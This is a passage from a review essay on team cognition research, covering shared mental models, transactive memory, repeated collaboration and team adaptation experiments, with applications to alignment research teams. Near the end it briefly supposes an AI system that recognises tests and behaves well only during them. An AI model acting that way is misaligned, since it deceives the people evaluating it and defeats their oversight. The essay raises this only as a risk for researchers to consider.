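Much more data supports the rising part of this curve than the falling part. In the yearly figures, every Q above 2.6 comes from 1945 to 1949, so anything else peculiar to Broadway in those five years could explain the decline. As a check, Uzzi and Spiro looked at the seasons from 1919 to 1930, when Q averaged 4.8, and found that about 90% of new shows flopped, compared with about 75% near the best value of Q. They call this check circumstantial. They conclude that, within their main data, too little cohesion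 hurt more than too much.

### Journals and video games

The second study Skilton cites is *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance* (Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues, 2005). The researchers modelled how teams form on Broadway and in four sciences, but tested performance only in the sciences, using almost 89,000 papers from 32 journals. In their model, a team adds members one by one. When a team that already has an experienced member adds another, q is the probability that the new member has worked with someone on the team before. They estimated q for each journal and compared it with the journal's impact factor, which is based on how often other papers cite its articles. The table shows the journals with the highest and lowest impact in each field.

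| Field | Highest impact | q | Lowest impact | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social psychology | *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | 0.74 | *Social Behavior and Personality* | above 1 |
| Economics | *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 0.58 | *Applied Economics* | above 1 |
| Ecology | *American Naturalist* | 0.70 | *Journal of Natural History* | above 1 |
| Astronomy | *Astronomical Journal* | 0.86 | *IAU Symposium* | 0.75 |

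A probability can't exceed 1. "Above 1" means that authors in that journal repeated their collaborations more than the model can reproduce.

In social psychology, economics and ecology, journals with more repeated collaboration had significantly lower impact, while those with a larger share of established authors had higher impact. In astronomy, there was no significant relationship between repeated collaboration and impact. Together, these results favour experienced people who have not worked with each other before, which is more specific than advising teams to bring in new people.

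However, Guimerà and colleagues compared journals, not teams, so each field contributes between six and ten data points, no matter how many papers the journals published. A low-impact journal may also serve a narrow specialty in which the same few people keep working together. The narrowness of the specialty could then explain both the repeated collaboration and the low impact.

The most useful recent study is *The Paradox of Familiarity*, which Georgia Tech publicized in April 2026. Karthik Ramachandran, Necati Tereyagoglu and Murat Unal studied 752 video games and 13,230 developers. They divided the developers into designers, who come up with ideas and features, and coordinators, such as producers, who fit everyone's work together. Familiarity among designers reduced sales by 15.4%, while familiarity among coordinators raised them by 9.1%. Games by familiar designers also had fewer features,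 which the researchers think explains the lower sales. Georgia Tech doesn't say how large a difference in familiarity these percentages reflect, so they show the direction of each effect but not how much sales would change if a particular team worked together again.

This split could explain why studies of repeated collaboration disagree. *Repeated Interactions and Improved Outcomes*, a study of 1,123 films, found higher revenue when certain people had worked together before. The producer's earlier work with other team members mattered more than some other repeated pairings. Producers coordinate, so this fits the video-game result better than it fits Skilton's finding about film crews. *Dilemma of repeat collaborations in creative projects* (2014), which uses Japanese and American patents, likewise describes opposing effects, with inventors developing as a team but the team also degenerating.

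By analogy, an alignment team might keep the same group running its projects for years but more frequently change who proposes experiments. This extrapolates a long way from data on game sales.

### Working together and thinking alike

These researchers counted how often people had worked together and inferred that the people had come to think alike, but none of them measured a mental model. Guimerà and colleagues assume that shared experience tends to make teammates' knowledge more similar.

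Skilton gives a reason to doubt this step. When a childhood-cancer specialist and a molecular neurobiologist work together, each learns how the other works and what matters to the group, but neither becomes an expert in the other's field. Their team models become more similar, while their task models may stay very different. He adds that what they learn can differ as long as it is compatible. That describes transactive memory at least as well as it describes a shared mental model, and Skilton lists transactive memory among the things that might do harm when a team carries them into a creative project. So even if repeated collaboration makes teams less creative, similar task models may not be the cause.

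Richard Rodgers and Oscar Hammerstein were close collaborators with very different styles when they wrote *Carousel* in 1945, two years after their first musical together. Uzzi and Spiro recount that Rodgers had specialized in cynical love songs, while Hammerstein was best at wide-eyed optimism. The pair wanted a big love song early in the show, before the leads had fallen in love, so they wrote songs about imaginary and future love. Uzzi and Spiro credit these songs to the combination of the two styles and to the close friendship that supported the gamble. Counting past collaborations would capture the friendship but not the difference in style.

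Familiarity also changes things other than mental models. *Varied Experience, Team Familiarity, and Learning* reports that familiar teams develop more psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up or admit a mistake without being punished, and that this explains the link between familiarity and team learning. People who feel safe should disclose more of their ideas, which is the opposite of what Skilton and Dooley predict. Ramachandran, however, thinks that designers who know each other too well may censor themselves, and both effects could occur in the same team.

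Reunited teams may also do worse because they choose worse projects. Skilton explains that people who already know how to work together can finish a project cheaply, which makes a mediocre idea worth doing. They may also settle on a project because none of them objects to it, or funders may approve a weak proposal because they trust the team. In each case, the members could be as inventive as ever once the work begins.

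Skilton tried to test this by checking whether projects closely related to a team's earlier ones did worse. They did not in either science or film, although related films were cheaper to make. This is some evidence against the view that old teams fail because they work with old ideas. It does not rule out that they fail because they choose weak projects, since a team can pick a poor project in a new area too. His measure of how closely films were related was crude, as it relied on genre, rating and release date.

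People also choose their partners. Uzzi and Spiro assume that Broadway artists return to collaborators they expect to succeed with. If so, reunited teams would look better than teams reunited at random, which could hide real harm from familiarity.

In the video-game study, familiarity hurt designers even when they had got to know each other in non-design roles. They are unlikely to have developed a shared model of design that way, but they might have developed a shared team model or just been comfortable working with friends. An experiment could separate the effects of shared task models and familiarity by training some strangers to use the same task model and some friends to use different ones, then counting the distinct ideas each group produces.

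### When researchers measure the models themselves

Few studies have measured both shared mental models and creativity. Santos, Uitdewilligen and Passos (2015) did so in *Why is your team more creative than mine?*, which studied teams in the Global Management Challenge, a business strategy competition. Contrary to the narrowing argument, teams with shared mental models were more creative, and more creative teams were more effective. Teams with shared models also had less conflict, which partly explained their greater creativity.

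The study examined conflict about the task itself, procedure and timing, as well as personal quarrels. This weakens a possible defense of creative abrasion, which is that the conflict that fell was the unproductive kind. On that view, members who agree on who does what, and by when, have more time to argue about ideas.

The two positions may still be compatible. These teams were in a competition, and they probably had fewer past projects to draw a shared model from than a film crew on its fifth film. The result is also correlational. Getting on well might lead team members both to see the task alike and to be more creative.

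Some similarity may also be necessary for a creative result. According to *Examining the fluidity of innovation teams* (2023), experts from different disciplines can picture a problem so differently that they cannot combine what they know, so their mental models have to converge before the team can carry out an idea. Like Skilton and Dooley's paper, this one is theoretical and presents no new data. The two papers mostly address different stages of a team's work, since too much similarity can hurt a team while it generates ideas and too little can hurt it when it has to build one of them.

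The best direct evidence that similar models can make teams less open-minded comes from another study of competition teams, in *Shared mental models and shared temporal cognitions*, a thesis by Santos (2016), the first of the three researchers. The study examined members' understanding of time, such as how to divide it among tasks. Among teams whose models were inaccurate, those with more similar models put less effort into learning by reflecting on their work, discussing errors and looking for ways to avoid them. This is not a measure of creativity, but it is close to what Skilton and Dooley have in mind.

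In another study in the thesis, similar models of the task and of time helped teams turn learning into better performance. So a team whose members agree gets more out of examining its mistakes if their shared model is accurate, but examines them less if it is wrong. An alignment team often cannot check whether its threat model is accurate, so it may not know which case applies to it.

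## The case for dividing knowledge among members

A team of five people who can each master ten topics covers fifty if nobody overlaps, but only ten if they all learn the same ones. The wider coverage is useful only if members can find the person who knows a given topic. Someone with a question outside her own ten topics would have to ask an average of 2.5 of her four colleagues if she approached them at random, but only one if she knew who had the answer.

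Supporters of transactive memory think that team members do not need the same picture of the work, as long as they know who knows what, trust each other's expertise and can combine it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues introduced the idea in 1985 to explain how couples remember things. One partner might keep track of birthdays, for instance, and the other of bills.

### How members come to divide what they know

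*Transactive Memory Systems* (Lewis and Herndon, 2011) describes transactive memory as knowledge divided among team members, together with three processes for using it: encoding, storage and retrieval.

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues give the example of a design team with one expert on user interfaces and another on hardware. If customers complain about a confusing menu, the complaint should go to the interface expert (encoding). She remembers the details so that her colleague doesn't have to (storage), and he asks her for them when he chooses a screen (retrieval). As they talk, they may also discover something neither of them knew, for example that a simpler menu would fit on a cheaper screen. Lewis and Herndon call these discoveries "integrations".

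Members start to divide knowledge when they learn something about each other's skills, sometimes from poor evidence. Lewis and Herndon describe a 2003 study by Hollingshead and Fraidin in which people used gender stereotypes to guess what their partners knew, and divided responsibilities accordingly. Experience can correct such guesses, and it also deepens the division, because members who rely on a colleague for a topic have less reason to learn it themselves, while the colleague learns more. In *Knowledge and performance in knowledge-worker teams*, Lewis (2004) followed 64 consulting teams of business students and proposed that transactive memory first emerges while a team is planning its project.

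Members can also be wrong about who knows what. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* therefore distinguishes the accuracy of members' beliefs about each other's expertise from how far members share them. This applies the distinction between accuracy and similarity to the team model. The case for dividing knowledge is thus partly a case for a shared mental model, because members who know different things about the task still need similar models of the team. Lewis and Herndon object to calling transactive memory just "a shared understanding of who knows what", because that leaves out the differences in what members know. Five people who all know the same ten topics, and know that they do, would meet that definition.

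### Building radios from memory

The best-known early experiment on work groups is Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*. The researchers taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in same-gender groups of three to recall the procedure and build a radio. Those who had trained in groups stayed together, while those who had trained alone joined new groups.

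The groups that had trained together recalled more and built better radios. The researchers also checked videotapes of the groups for three signs of transactive memory: whether members specialized in remembering different parts of the procedure, whether they worked together smoothly, and whether they trusted each other's knowledge of radios. They concluded that training together had helped mainly by building transactive memory.

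A guide to research measures from UC San Diego notes that Liang and colleagues inferred transactive memory from these signs rather than measuring it directly. Training together may also have given members more similar task models, so comparing the two kinds of training cannot by itself separate the benefit of similar models from the benefit of specializing. Still, nobody gave the members separate roles, so if they specialized, they did so on their own after learning the same task.

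### Fifteen statements about a team

Researchers can film three people building a radio, but a consulting project that lasts for months is harder to film. Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, developed a survey in which members rate 15 statements about the three signs: specialization, credibility (whether members trust each other's knowledge) and coordination. Lewis tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 student consulting teams and 27 teams from technology companies.

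The survey measures specialization, credibility and coordination as indirect signs of transactive memory. Lewis and Herndon warn against interpreting any one of them alone, because a team with a strict hierarchy and a good schedule may coordinate very well without transactive memory. Only high scores on all three together are a reason to infer that a team has it.

Austin (2003), in *Transactive memory in organizational groups*, measured the parts more directly in established groups at a clothing and sporting goods company. He combined how much a group knew, how specialized its members were, how much they agreed on who knew what, and whether they were right. Groups with higher combined scores for their tasks and outside contacts tended to perform better. This approach takes more work than the survey, but it can detect a team that confidently sends its questions to the wrong person.

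### A comparison that changed direction

Two of the meta-analyses compared divided knowledge with shared mental models (similarity and accuracy combined). In 2010, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that divided knowledge predicted both performance and team process better than shared mental models did. In the 2017 update, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found that divided knowledge still predicted process better, but shared mental models predicted performance better. The table gives the corrected correlations, with the number of results in brackets.

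| | 2010 | 2017 | Implied average of the added results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: shared mental models | 0.32 (33) | 0.39 (55) | 0.45 (22) |
| Performance: divided knowledge | 0.44 (26) | 0.29 (62) | 0.19 (36) |
| Process: shared mental models | 0.29 (15) | 0.32 (31) | 0.34 (16) |
| Process: divided knowledge | 0.62 (10) | 0.44 (14) | 0.30 (4) |

(The text of the 2017 paper swaps the counts of 55 and 62. The table here follows the paper's own table.)

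The last column is a rough calculation that does not appear in either paper. It assumes that the update kept the 2010 results unchanged and weighted each result by its number of teams. For example, the value for divided knowledge and performance is (3,766 × 0.29 − 1,510 × 0.44) / 2,256, or about 0.19.

On this calculation, the newer studies differ sharply from the older ones. In the newer studies, divided knowledge has only a weak link with performance and no lead for process, so its overall lead for process comes from the ten older results. The four newer results cover 662 teams, an average of about 165 each, so one or two unusually large studies may have lowered the figure.

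The link between divided knowledge and process also varies widely across settings, from almost none to very strong (80% credibility interval 0.02 to 0.86).

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that as teams have become more specialized and dispersed, they may have come to depend more on a common understanding of the problem. They cite a 2014 study of combat teams in which agreement on goals mattered more than specialized expertise. Their explanation may be right, but they did not test it, and one could as easily argue that more specialized teams have a greater need to know who knows what.

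### What the measures have in common

The comparison is also mostly indirect, because only four of the 65 studies in the 2010 meta-analysis examined both shared mental models and transactive memory. The rest of the comparison is between different teams, often using different kinds of measures. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus themselves warn that the type of knowledge is confounded with differences in method, sample and setting.

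Overlap between measures may explain part of the link between divided knowledge and team process. In Lewis's survey, members rate how well they coordinate, and researchers also count coordination as part of team process, so the correlation partly compares coordination with itself. In the five field studies from 2010, divided knowledge and process correlated at 0.85, which is suspiciously high for two different things. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus instead interpret the correlation as a sign that the benefits of transactive memory emerge over time in real teams.

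Their results separate studies that measured only specialization from those that measured transactive memory as a whole, including trust and coordination. Specialization alone had a correlation of 0.55 with process, still well above the 0.29 for shared mental models. Its correlation with performance was 0.35, barely above the 0.32 for shared mental models, while the broader measures had a correlation of 0.47 with performance. The comparison is rough, but much of the early lead for performance may have come from trust and good coordination within teams rather than from dividing knowledge itself.

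Divided knowledge led by more when researchers used objective scores (0.42 to 0.26) than when they used ratings (0.50 to 0.42), so generous raters do not seem to explain its lead.

The mix of teams could also have contributed to the reversal. Even in the 2010 results, divided knowledge predicted the performance of decision-making teams less well than shared mental models did (0.30 versus 0.40), even though DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected it to matter most in those teams because they have to pool information. It was the better predictor in action teams (0.47 versus 0.25). A database with more decision-making teams would therefore tend to favour shared mental models, although neither paper shows that this caused the reversal.

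None of this shows whether divided or shared knowledge helps performance more. To find out, researchers would have to measure both in the same teams, and preferably train some teams to divide their knowledge and others to share it.

### When a divided team has to talk

Dividing knowledge risks that members never put the parts together. Teams with diverse expertise are the least likely to share information that only one member has, even though they stand to gain the most from sharing it. *Information elaboration and team performance* (Resick, Murase and colleagues, 2014) examines when such teams benefit from discussing their information in depth.

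The researchers assigned 272 students to 68 four-person teams, each of which governed a city in the computer game SimCity 4. One member handled planning, another finance, another public works and the last social welfare. Each trained separately for their role. The teams then made nine rounds of decisions covering 36 simulated months. The researchers measured performance by each city's final population.

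For the first five rounds, all teams faced the same conditions. Then 33 randomly chosen teams faced four disasters in a row, such as fires and tornadoes, each damaging a different part of the city. The other 35 teams continued without disasters. Raters who could not see the population figures watched recordings and judged how thoroughly members explained, questioned and integrated each other's information.

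In the cities hit by disasters, teams that scored one standard deviation higher on this kind of discussion ended with populations 0.55 standard deviations larger. In the stable cities, the difference was 0.16, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The amount of talking did not predict performance, so the benefit seems to come from what teams do with their information. When conditions are stable, each specialist can probably rely on their usual routines, but a tornado that destroys a power plant affects finance and planning as well as public works.

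Resick and colleagues also measured how similarly members understood the links between 12 strategic decisions, such as raising taxes and building schools. Teams with more similar models had more in-depth discussions. The researchers conclude that similar models gave members a basis for exchanging information and did not make their decisions rigid. They did not measure rigidity separately, so the conclusion about rigidity is weaker.

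Although the disasters were random, the thoroughness of discussion was not, so teams that discussed things thoroughly may have differed in other ways that helped them in a crisis. The raters' scores averaged 4.53 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.09, so most teams must have scored near the top and a few far below it. Those few could strongly influence the result. Because every team had the same four roles, the experiment cannot show whether dividing the knowledge was a good idea.

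### Cognition as something a team does

In their theory of interactive team cognition, Nancy Cooke and her colleagues argue that team cognition is an activity that takes place mostly in what members say to each other. They reject the other views' shared assumption that it consists of knowledge in members' heads. They also argue that it depends on context and that researchers should study it by observing the team as a whole, not by adding up individual answers.

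Two drone crews could give identical answers to every questionnaire and still coordinate differently. One navigator might tell the pilot about a new restriction as soon as she sees it, while the other waits until the pilot asks. Paired ratings and Lewis's survey could miss this difference, but it may determine whether the drone reaches its target. *Team coordination dynamics* presents a measure meant to capture such differences by tracking how coordination fluctuates from moment to moment in three-person drone crews.

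Cooke also cites a result with teams that returned after a break of several weeks. The teams differed unexpectedly, although their members' knowledge had not changed, and she takes this as support for the theory. The result is good evidence that something besides the measured knowledge matters, but weaker evidence that knowledge doesn't, because a test can easily miss the relevant knowledge. Different ways of eliciting the same students' mental models, for example, produced scores that hardly agreed.

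If team cognition simply is interaction, as the theory holds, then nobody can ask whether good team cognition leads to good interaction. The theory also leaves unexplained why the first navigator speaks up early. She may do so because she knows what the pilot needs, and the idea of a shared mental model began with that kind of explanation. It is more useful to claim only that people who want to understand a team should watch it work as well as question its members.

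Researchers have not settled the matter. A recent review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, still presents shared, interactive and distributed cognition as separate perspectives.

### What each view would have a team build

Advocates of similar models would train members to see the main decisions and their consequences in the same way. Resick and colleagues recommend this even for teams of specialists, because it should help them discuss what they know.

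An advocate of dividing knowledge would give each topic an owner, make sure everyone knows who it is, and have members train together. General training in teamwork may also help. In Prichard and Ashleigh (2007), *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance*, teams trained in problem-solving, goal setting, role allocation and interpersonal skills had more transactive memory and performed better than untrained teams. The obvious risk of dividing knowledge is that when an owner leaves, the team loses what that person knew about the topic.

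On the interactive view, a team should mostly practise working together under varied conditions. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) recommends "perturbation training", in which simulations disrupt a team's usual way of coordinating so that members have to find another. This is meant to give them experience they can use in situations nobody has rehearsed.

An alignment team could test its transactive memory with little effort. Each member would write down, without consulting the others, whom they would ask about ten topics, such as the training code or the design of a particular safety test. The team could compare the lists to see how far members agree, then ask the people named a few real questions to see whether the lists are right. A team often has no similar way to check whether its threat model is right.

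Dividing knowledge may still do little to help the team choose between threat models. Lewis and Herndon propose that transactive memory helps most when members can split a task into parts, have the same goal, and can demonstrate that an answer is correct. Where they cannot, diverse expertise may make disagreements worse. Lewis and Herndon did not test these hypotheses, and applying them to alignment research is a further inference. If they hold there, an alignment team would gain more from dividing knowledge when it builds and runs an experiment, where members can demonstrate that something is a bug, than when it decides which dangers to study.

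## Do shared models help or hurt when the task or the team changes?

*Building team effectiveness through adaptation* (2019) points out that when a team's task changes, the members' shared mental model may no longer fit it. People who value coordination would expect members who see things alike to regroup faster, while those who worry about narrowing would expect them to keep doing what used to work. Supporters of divided knowledge would say that members mainly need to know who can deal with the new problem. Researchers can test these predictions by changing the task in a laboratory.

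### The drop and the recovery

In most of these experiments, a team practises a task until it does it reasonably well. The researchers then change something, such as the rules or the resources, and keep measuring performance. It usually drops at once and may recover as members find new ways of working. The drop and the recovery can have different causes. Right after the change, members have little time to think and must rely on what they already know. Later they can abandon old routines and try others.

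To separate the two, researchers often fit an equation like this to the scores:

performance = a + b × (rounds so far) + c × (0 before the change, 1 after it) + d × (rounds since the change)

Suppose a team scores 20, 22 and 24, the rules change, and it then scores 14, 19 and 24. Before the change it gains 2 points a round, so b is 2. The old trend would have brought it to 26 in the fourth round, but it scores 14, so the drop, c, is −12. After the change it gains 5 points a round, 3 more than before, so d is 3.

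The new task is often harder, so a large drop in performance does not show that a team adapted badly. Comparing teams that faced the same change is more informative.

### Tank platoons and a card game

The best-known evidence against the idea that shared mental models make teams rigid is Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*. In the study, 237 undergraduates in 79 teams of three played a simple tank simulation. The researchers varied the leaders' briefings, whether teams trained in how to interact, and whether the environment was routine or novel. Both the briefings and the training affected members' mental models, which in turn improved communication and performance. Mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly in novel environments than in routine ones. If shared models tied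 teams to old habits, the link should have been weaker there.

However, these models concerned how the team worked together. Knowing which teammate needs a warning, and when, is still useful in a place the team has never seen, unlike knowing where the enemy usually hides. The result is therefore good evidence that team models help in new conditions, but weaker evidence about whether a task model helps when the change has made it wrong.

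A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Meeting the challenge of workplace change*, 62 teams of three Chinese university students played a card game with either cooperative or competitive rewards. Shared mental models no longer predicted performance once the environment became uncertain. Teams with cooperative rewards did better, which the researchers attribute to members updating their shared model. Both results would make sense if a shared model helps in new conditions only when it still applies or members revise it. But the two experiments used different tasks, which could also explain the difference.

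### Does revising a model matter more than starting with a good one?

*Mental model updating and team adaptation* (Uitdewilligen, Waller and Pitariu, 2013) examined both the models that teams started with and how much members updated them. Teams that updated more performed better after the change, and the new patterns of interaction they developed accounted for this link. The study found no evidence that teams with more similar or more accurate starting models updated more, though this does not show that such models made updating harder.

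*Building Team Adaptive Capacity* (Randall, Resick and DeChurch, 2011) used SimCity 4, the same city-building game as Resick's later disaster experiment. Each of 74 three-person teams ran one city for 24 simulated months and then took over another. The first city had a congested centre surrounded by empty land, so it grew best when teams developed that land and built roads and power plants. The second had almost no empty land, and teams did best there when they allowed denser building, cut property taxes and gave city departments more money.

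In the second city, 22% of teams started with the same two strategies they had started with in the first. Among the worst-performing third of teams, 48% did this, while none of the top third did. The narrowing view would predict this pattern, but a team could also have repeated its strategies because one dominant member insisted on them, rather than because of a shared model.

Teams with more similar models of the new city's main decisions adopted the useful strategies sooner (correlation 0.36), and so did teams with more accurate models (0.41). But neither similarity nor accuracy was significantly correlated with the city's final population (−0.03 and 0.11). When the researchers estimated each step separately, teams one standard deviation higher on similarity adopted the strategies 0.23 standard deviations sooner, and teams that adopted them one standard deviation sooner ended with a population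 0.26 standard deviations larger. Multiplying the two estimates gives a population gain of only 0.06 standard deviations for each standard deviation of similarity, which is far too small to detect with 74 teams.

The researchers also didn't measure the models until after three of the four rounds of decisions in the second city. A team that happened to cut taxes early could have watched the population grow and then rated the decisions more accurately. The study therefore can't show whether the accurate model or the good decisions came first, and it can't compare a team's starting model with its revised one.

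One part of the study does support a causal claim. After the first city and before the second, every team watched a video in which the mayor described six strategies that other cities had used. For 38 randomly chosen teams, he also explained why those cities had chosen each one. These teams developed more similar and more accurate models and switched strategies sooner, but their final populations were hardly any larger. Because the explanation improved both similarity and accuracy, we can't tell which sped up the switch.

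### Drawing the model before the change

A team can also prepare for change by putting its model on paper. Santos, Uitdewilligen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of a Concept Mapping Intervention on Shared Cognition* with 44 teams of three students. Each team had a fire brigade commander, a police officer and a chemical expert, who tried to limit the costs of a series of fires. They had to share information to do well. For example, only the commander knew how many people were in each building, but the police officer needed that number to plan an evacuation.

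The teams worked through six ten-minute scenarios. After the second, 23 teams spent 20 minutes making a concept map. Each member wrote up to five important actions or pieces of information on notes and explained them to the others. They then discussed how the items were related, arranged the notes around the words "team performance" and rated the strength of each link from 1 to 7. In the other 21 teams, each member solved a crossword puzzle alone.

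The task changed after the third scenario. Until then, teams had enough resources for every fire, so they did best by using them efficiently. From the fourth scenario on, they had too few and had to decide which fires mattered most. Chemicals also became more important, and sometimes a team did better to let a building burn because putting out the fire would have polluted the groundwater.

Average costs rose from about 5,900 per scenario to about 16,500, at least partly because the new scenarios were harder. The maps did not significantly affect the initial drop in performance, but they improved the recovery. The table shows the costs implied by the equation Santos and colleagues fitted, rounded to the nearest hundred.

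| Scenario after the change | Crossword teams | Concept-map teams |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16,400 | 17,400 |
| Second | 17,100 | 16,700 |
| Third | 17,800 | 16,100 |

Costs fell by about 660 per scenario in the teams that had drawn maps and rose by about 690 in the others. This difference in trend was statistically significant, but part of it arose because the map teams started out worse. In the last scenario, the correlation between having drawn a map and performance was only 0.20, which is not significant with 44 teams. The experiment therefore shows a better trend for the map teams after the change, but not that they ended up clearly better.

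The crossword could also explain some of the difference. The crossword teams worked alone while the map teams talked, which may have made them less inclined to work together afterwards. Santos and colleagues raise this possibility but argue against it because the crossword teams did no worse in the third scenario, before the change. But teams had enough resources for everything in that scenario, so the harm might not have shown. A fairer comparison would give the other teams something to discuss together, as the researchers suggest for future studies.

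### What the maps changed

After drawing the maps, teams had more similar and more accurate task models, and they knew better who was expert in what. To find out which of these explained the faster recovery, the researchers controlled for each in turn. The maps no longer had a significant effect once they controlled for either the similarity or the accuracy of task models. Controlling for this knowledge of expertise made little difference.

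This favours shared task models over transactive memory, even though the members had sharply divided roles. Santos and colleagues point out that only the task changed, and suggest that transactive memory might matter more if a team lost one of its experts.

In an analysis done after the main tests, the maps helped teams recover only if they led to accurate task models. This is only weak evidence that similarity without accuracy doesn't help, because most teams with accurate models also had similar ones. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was between 0.88 and 0.95 in every scenario, compared with 0.57 for the task models of Lim and Klein's infantry teams. Santos and colleagues do not report the same analysis for similarity.

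The ratings also varied a lot from one scenario to the next. Similarity measured just before the change correlated at 0.44 with performance in the last scenario, but similarity measured one scenario later correlated at only 0.11. If starting models mattered less than revised ones, the later measurement should have predicted performance better. The measure may be unreliable, since each member rated only ten pairs of concepts.

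Another experiment would better separate the effects of similarity from those of accuracy. Researchers could teach members of some teams the same wrong model and members of other teams different wrong models, then change the task and see which teams correct themselves sooner.

The closest evidence is correlational. *When shared cognition leads to closed minds* (Santos, Passos and Uitdewilligen, 2016) studied 68 teams that ran simulated companies for five weeks. This appears to be the study of timing in Santos's thesis, in which teams with similar but inaccurate models put less effort into learning. The article adds that teams that reported more learning also reported adapting better (correlation 0.67), and that teams that reported adapting better had somewhat higher share prices (0.31).

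However, the same people rated both learning and adaptation, so a good opinion of the team could have raised both ratings. Learning had no significant correlation with share price (−0.14). Agreeing on a wrong model may well have made teams less willing to examine their work, but the study gives little reason to think that this lowered their share price.

### Practising with disruptions

In perturbation training, a trainer disrupts the team on purpose instead of improving members' models. Santos and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen as evidence that this improves the coordination a team needs to adapt.

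But experience with disruptions does not always help. *Shedding Light on Team Adaptation* (Georganta, Stracke and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 144 teams in total, but only the first compares teams with and without such experience. In that experiment, 72 teams of four played a simplified board game in which they defended a spaceship. Half faced a different disruption, such as losing a member or having fewer resources, in each of the first three rounds. The other half played those rounds without disruptions. In the fourth round, every team faced a stronger enemy.

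The teams that had experienced disruptions did no better against it. Observers who rated recordings of the fourth round found no significant difference in how well the two groups assessed the situation, planned, acted and learned. The correlation between experience and performance was 0.00.

Georganta and colleagues suggest that three rounds of ordinary practice may have prepared teams as well as three disruptions did, or that facing the disruptions in a row may have tired teams out. The game may also have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since the average score in the last round was 3.14 out of 4. The researchers chose the number of teams to detect a medium-to-large effect, so they could have missed a small one.

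In the second experiment, 72 teams of three each made two advertising posters. Some teams temporarily lost their materials while making the first poster and a member while making the second. The other teams had these disruptions in the opposite order. Because every team faced a disruption both times, the experiment cannot show whether experience of disruptions helps. It compared two types of experience, but any difference on the second poster could come from the earlier disruption or the current one.

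Adapting well had mixed results in the second experiment. Teams that were better at assessing the disruption, planning and acting made more creative posters but chose worse arguments to put on them. Perhaps they concentrated on one part of the task at the expense of the other.

These results count against the idea that any experience of disruption makes a team more adaptable. They do not count against shared mental models, because neither experiment measured them. Nor do they refute perturbation training, which deliberately constrains how members coordinate, whereas most of Georganta's disruptions changed the circumstances.

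### When members leave or join

If the team changes but the task does not, the task model can stay accurate while the team model becomes outdated. Members may still know what has to be done but be wrong about who will do it.

Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, tested this with 60 student teams who acted as hospital waiting room staff. They dealt with patients on video, kept records, processed insurance claims and then sorted patients by how urgently they needed care. After the first half, 15 teams of three lost a member, and another 15 swapped one for someone from another team who had experience of the task. The remaining 30 teams, half with two members and half with three, did not change. Bedwell compared the teams that had shrunk to two with the stable pairs, so that team size would not distort the result.

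The stable teams of three improved by 1.87 points in the second half, while those with a replacement improved by only 0.13. This is weaker evidence that swapping a member hurts a team than the gap suggests. By chance, the stable teams had scored 0.67 points lower in the first half, before anyone moved, which accounts for more than a third of the gap. The difference in improvement was also significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. Teams that lost a member without a replacement improved more than the stable pairs (1.40 versus 0.67), though not significantly.

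Whether losing a member made the remaining two people's models less similar depended on how Bedwell measured similarity. A correlation compares the pattern of two people's ratings, while a distance measure compares the ratings themselves. Suppose one person rates four links 4, 5, 4 and 4, and another rates them 2, 3, 2 and 2. The pattern is identical, so the correlation is a perfect 1. But each rating differs by 2 points, so the distance between them is

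√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4

Two people can agree on which link is strongest but not on how strong any of the links are. Measured by correlation, the teams that had lost a member had models of the task, and of roles and interaction, that were about as similar as those of the stable pairs. Measured by distance, their models of roles and interaction were further apart than the stable pairs' models, and their task models were too, though less clearly. Losing a colleague may therefore leave people in agreement about which roles depend on each other most, but not about how strongly. The remaining members also knew each other's personalities less well than the stable pairs did, but this difference was significant only by correlation.

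In the planned tests, the similarity of members' mental models did not predict how much a team improved on either measure. The study therefore does not support the theory that a change of members hurts performance by making models less similar.

Bedwell then tested each personality trait separately. On the distance measure, teams improved more when they judged each other's agreeableness more accurately, but also when they judged each other's openness to experience less accurately. The two results are equally significant, but the discussion does not mention the second. With so many tests, a few such results will appear by chance, so neither is good evidence.

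A change of members can also make a team's transactive memory outdated. In a 2007 experiment by Lewis and others, groups that had some members replaced reportedly kept relying on the division of knowledge their original members had developed, even though it no longer suited them. An entirely new group would have no earlier division to rely on.

This suggests that an alignment team should check again who knows what whenever someone joins or leaves. If the colleague who understood the training code has left, the others may assume that her replacement understands it too, and the replacement may not realize that they expect this.

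### New rules and problems nobody understands

The changes in these experiments were new to the teams, but the researchers had designed them and could work out what a good response would be. Before their experiment, Randall and colleagues tried nine strategies in each simulated city, one at a time, to see which made it grow most. This gave them a standard for judging how well a team had adapted. When a team faces a problem that nobody understands, neither the team nor the researchers studying it have such a standard.

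Many of the changes were also obvious. In SimCity, the mayor told the teams they were taking over a different city, and in the hospital simulation, a member left. Even so, more than a fifth of the SimCity teams started with the same two strategies as before.

An alignment team may get no such signal. Suppose its members trust test results, like the two invented researchers who agreed and were wrong. If a new system recognizes the tests and behaves well only during them, the results will look as good as ever, and the members will see no reason to revise their shared model even though it is now wrong. None of these experiments included that kind of change.

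The experiments on task changes also gave teams minutes to adapt, while researchers often have weeks. So the immediate drop in performance, when members have no time to think, probably matters less to an alignment team than the recovery. That makes the faster recovery of the map teams more encouraging, although it comes from a single experiment with students.

However, most of these teams had held their old model for no more than an hour or two, while Skilton and Dooley worry about models that people carry over from earlier projects. A student who has just learned to put out simulated fires has little reason to defend the first method that worked, but a researcher who has spent years on one threat model, and has published and hired based on it, may find it much harder to give up. The laboratory results could therefore understate how much an old shared model holds a team back.

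## Do shared models distort judgement when evidence is ambiguous?

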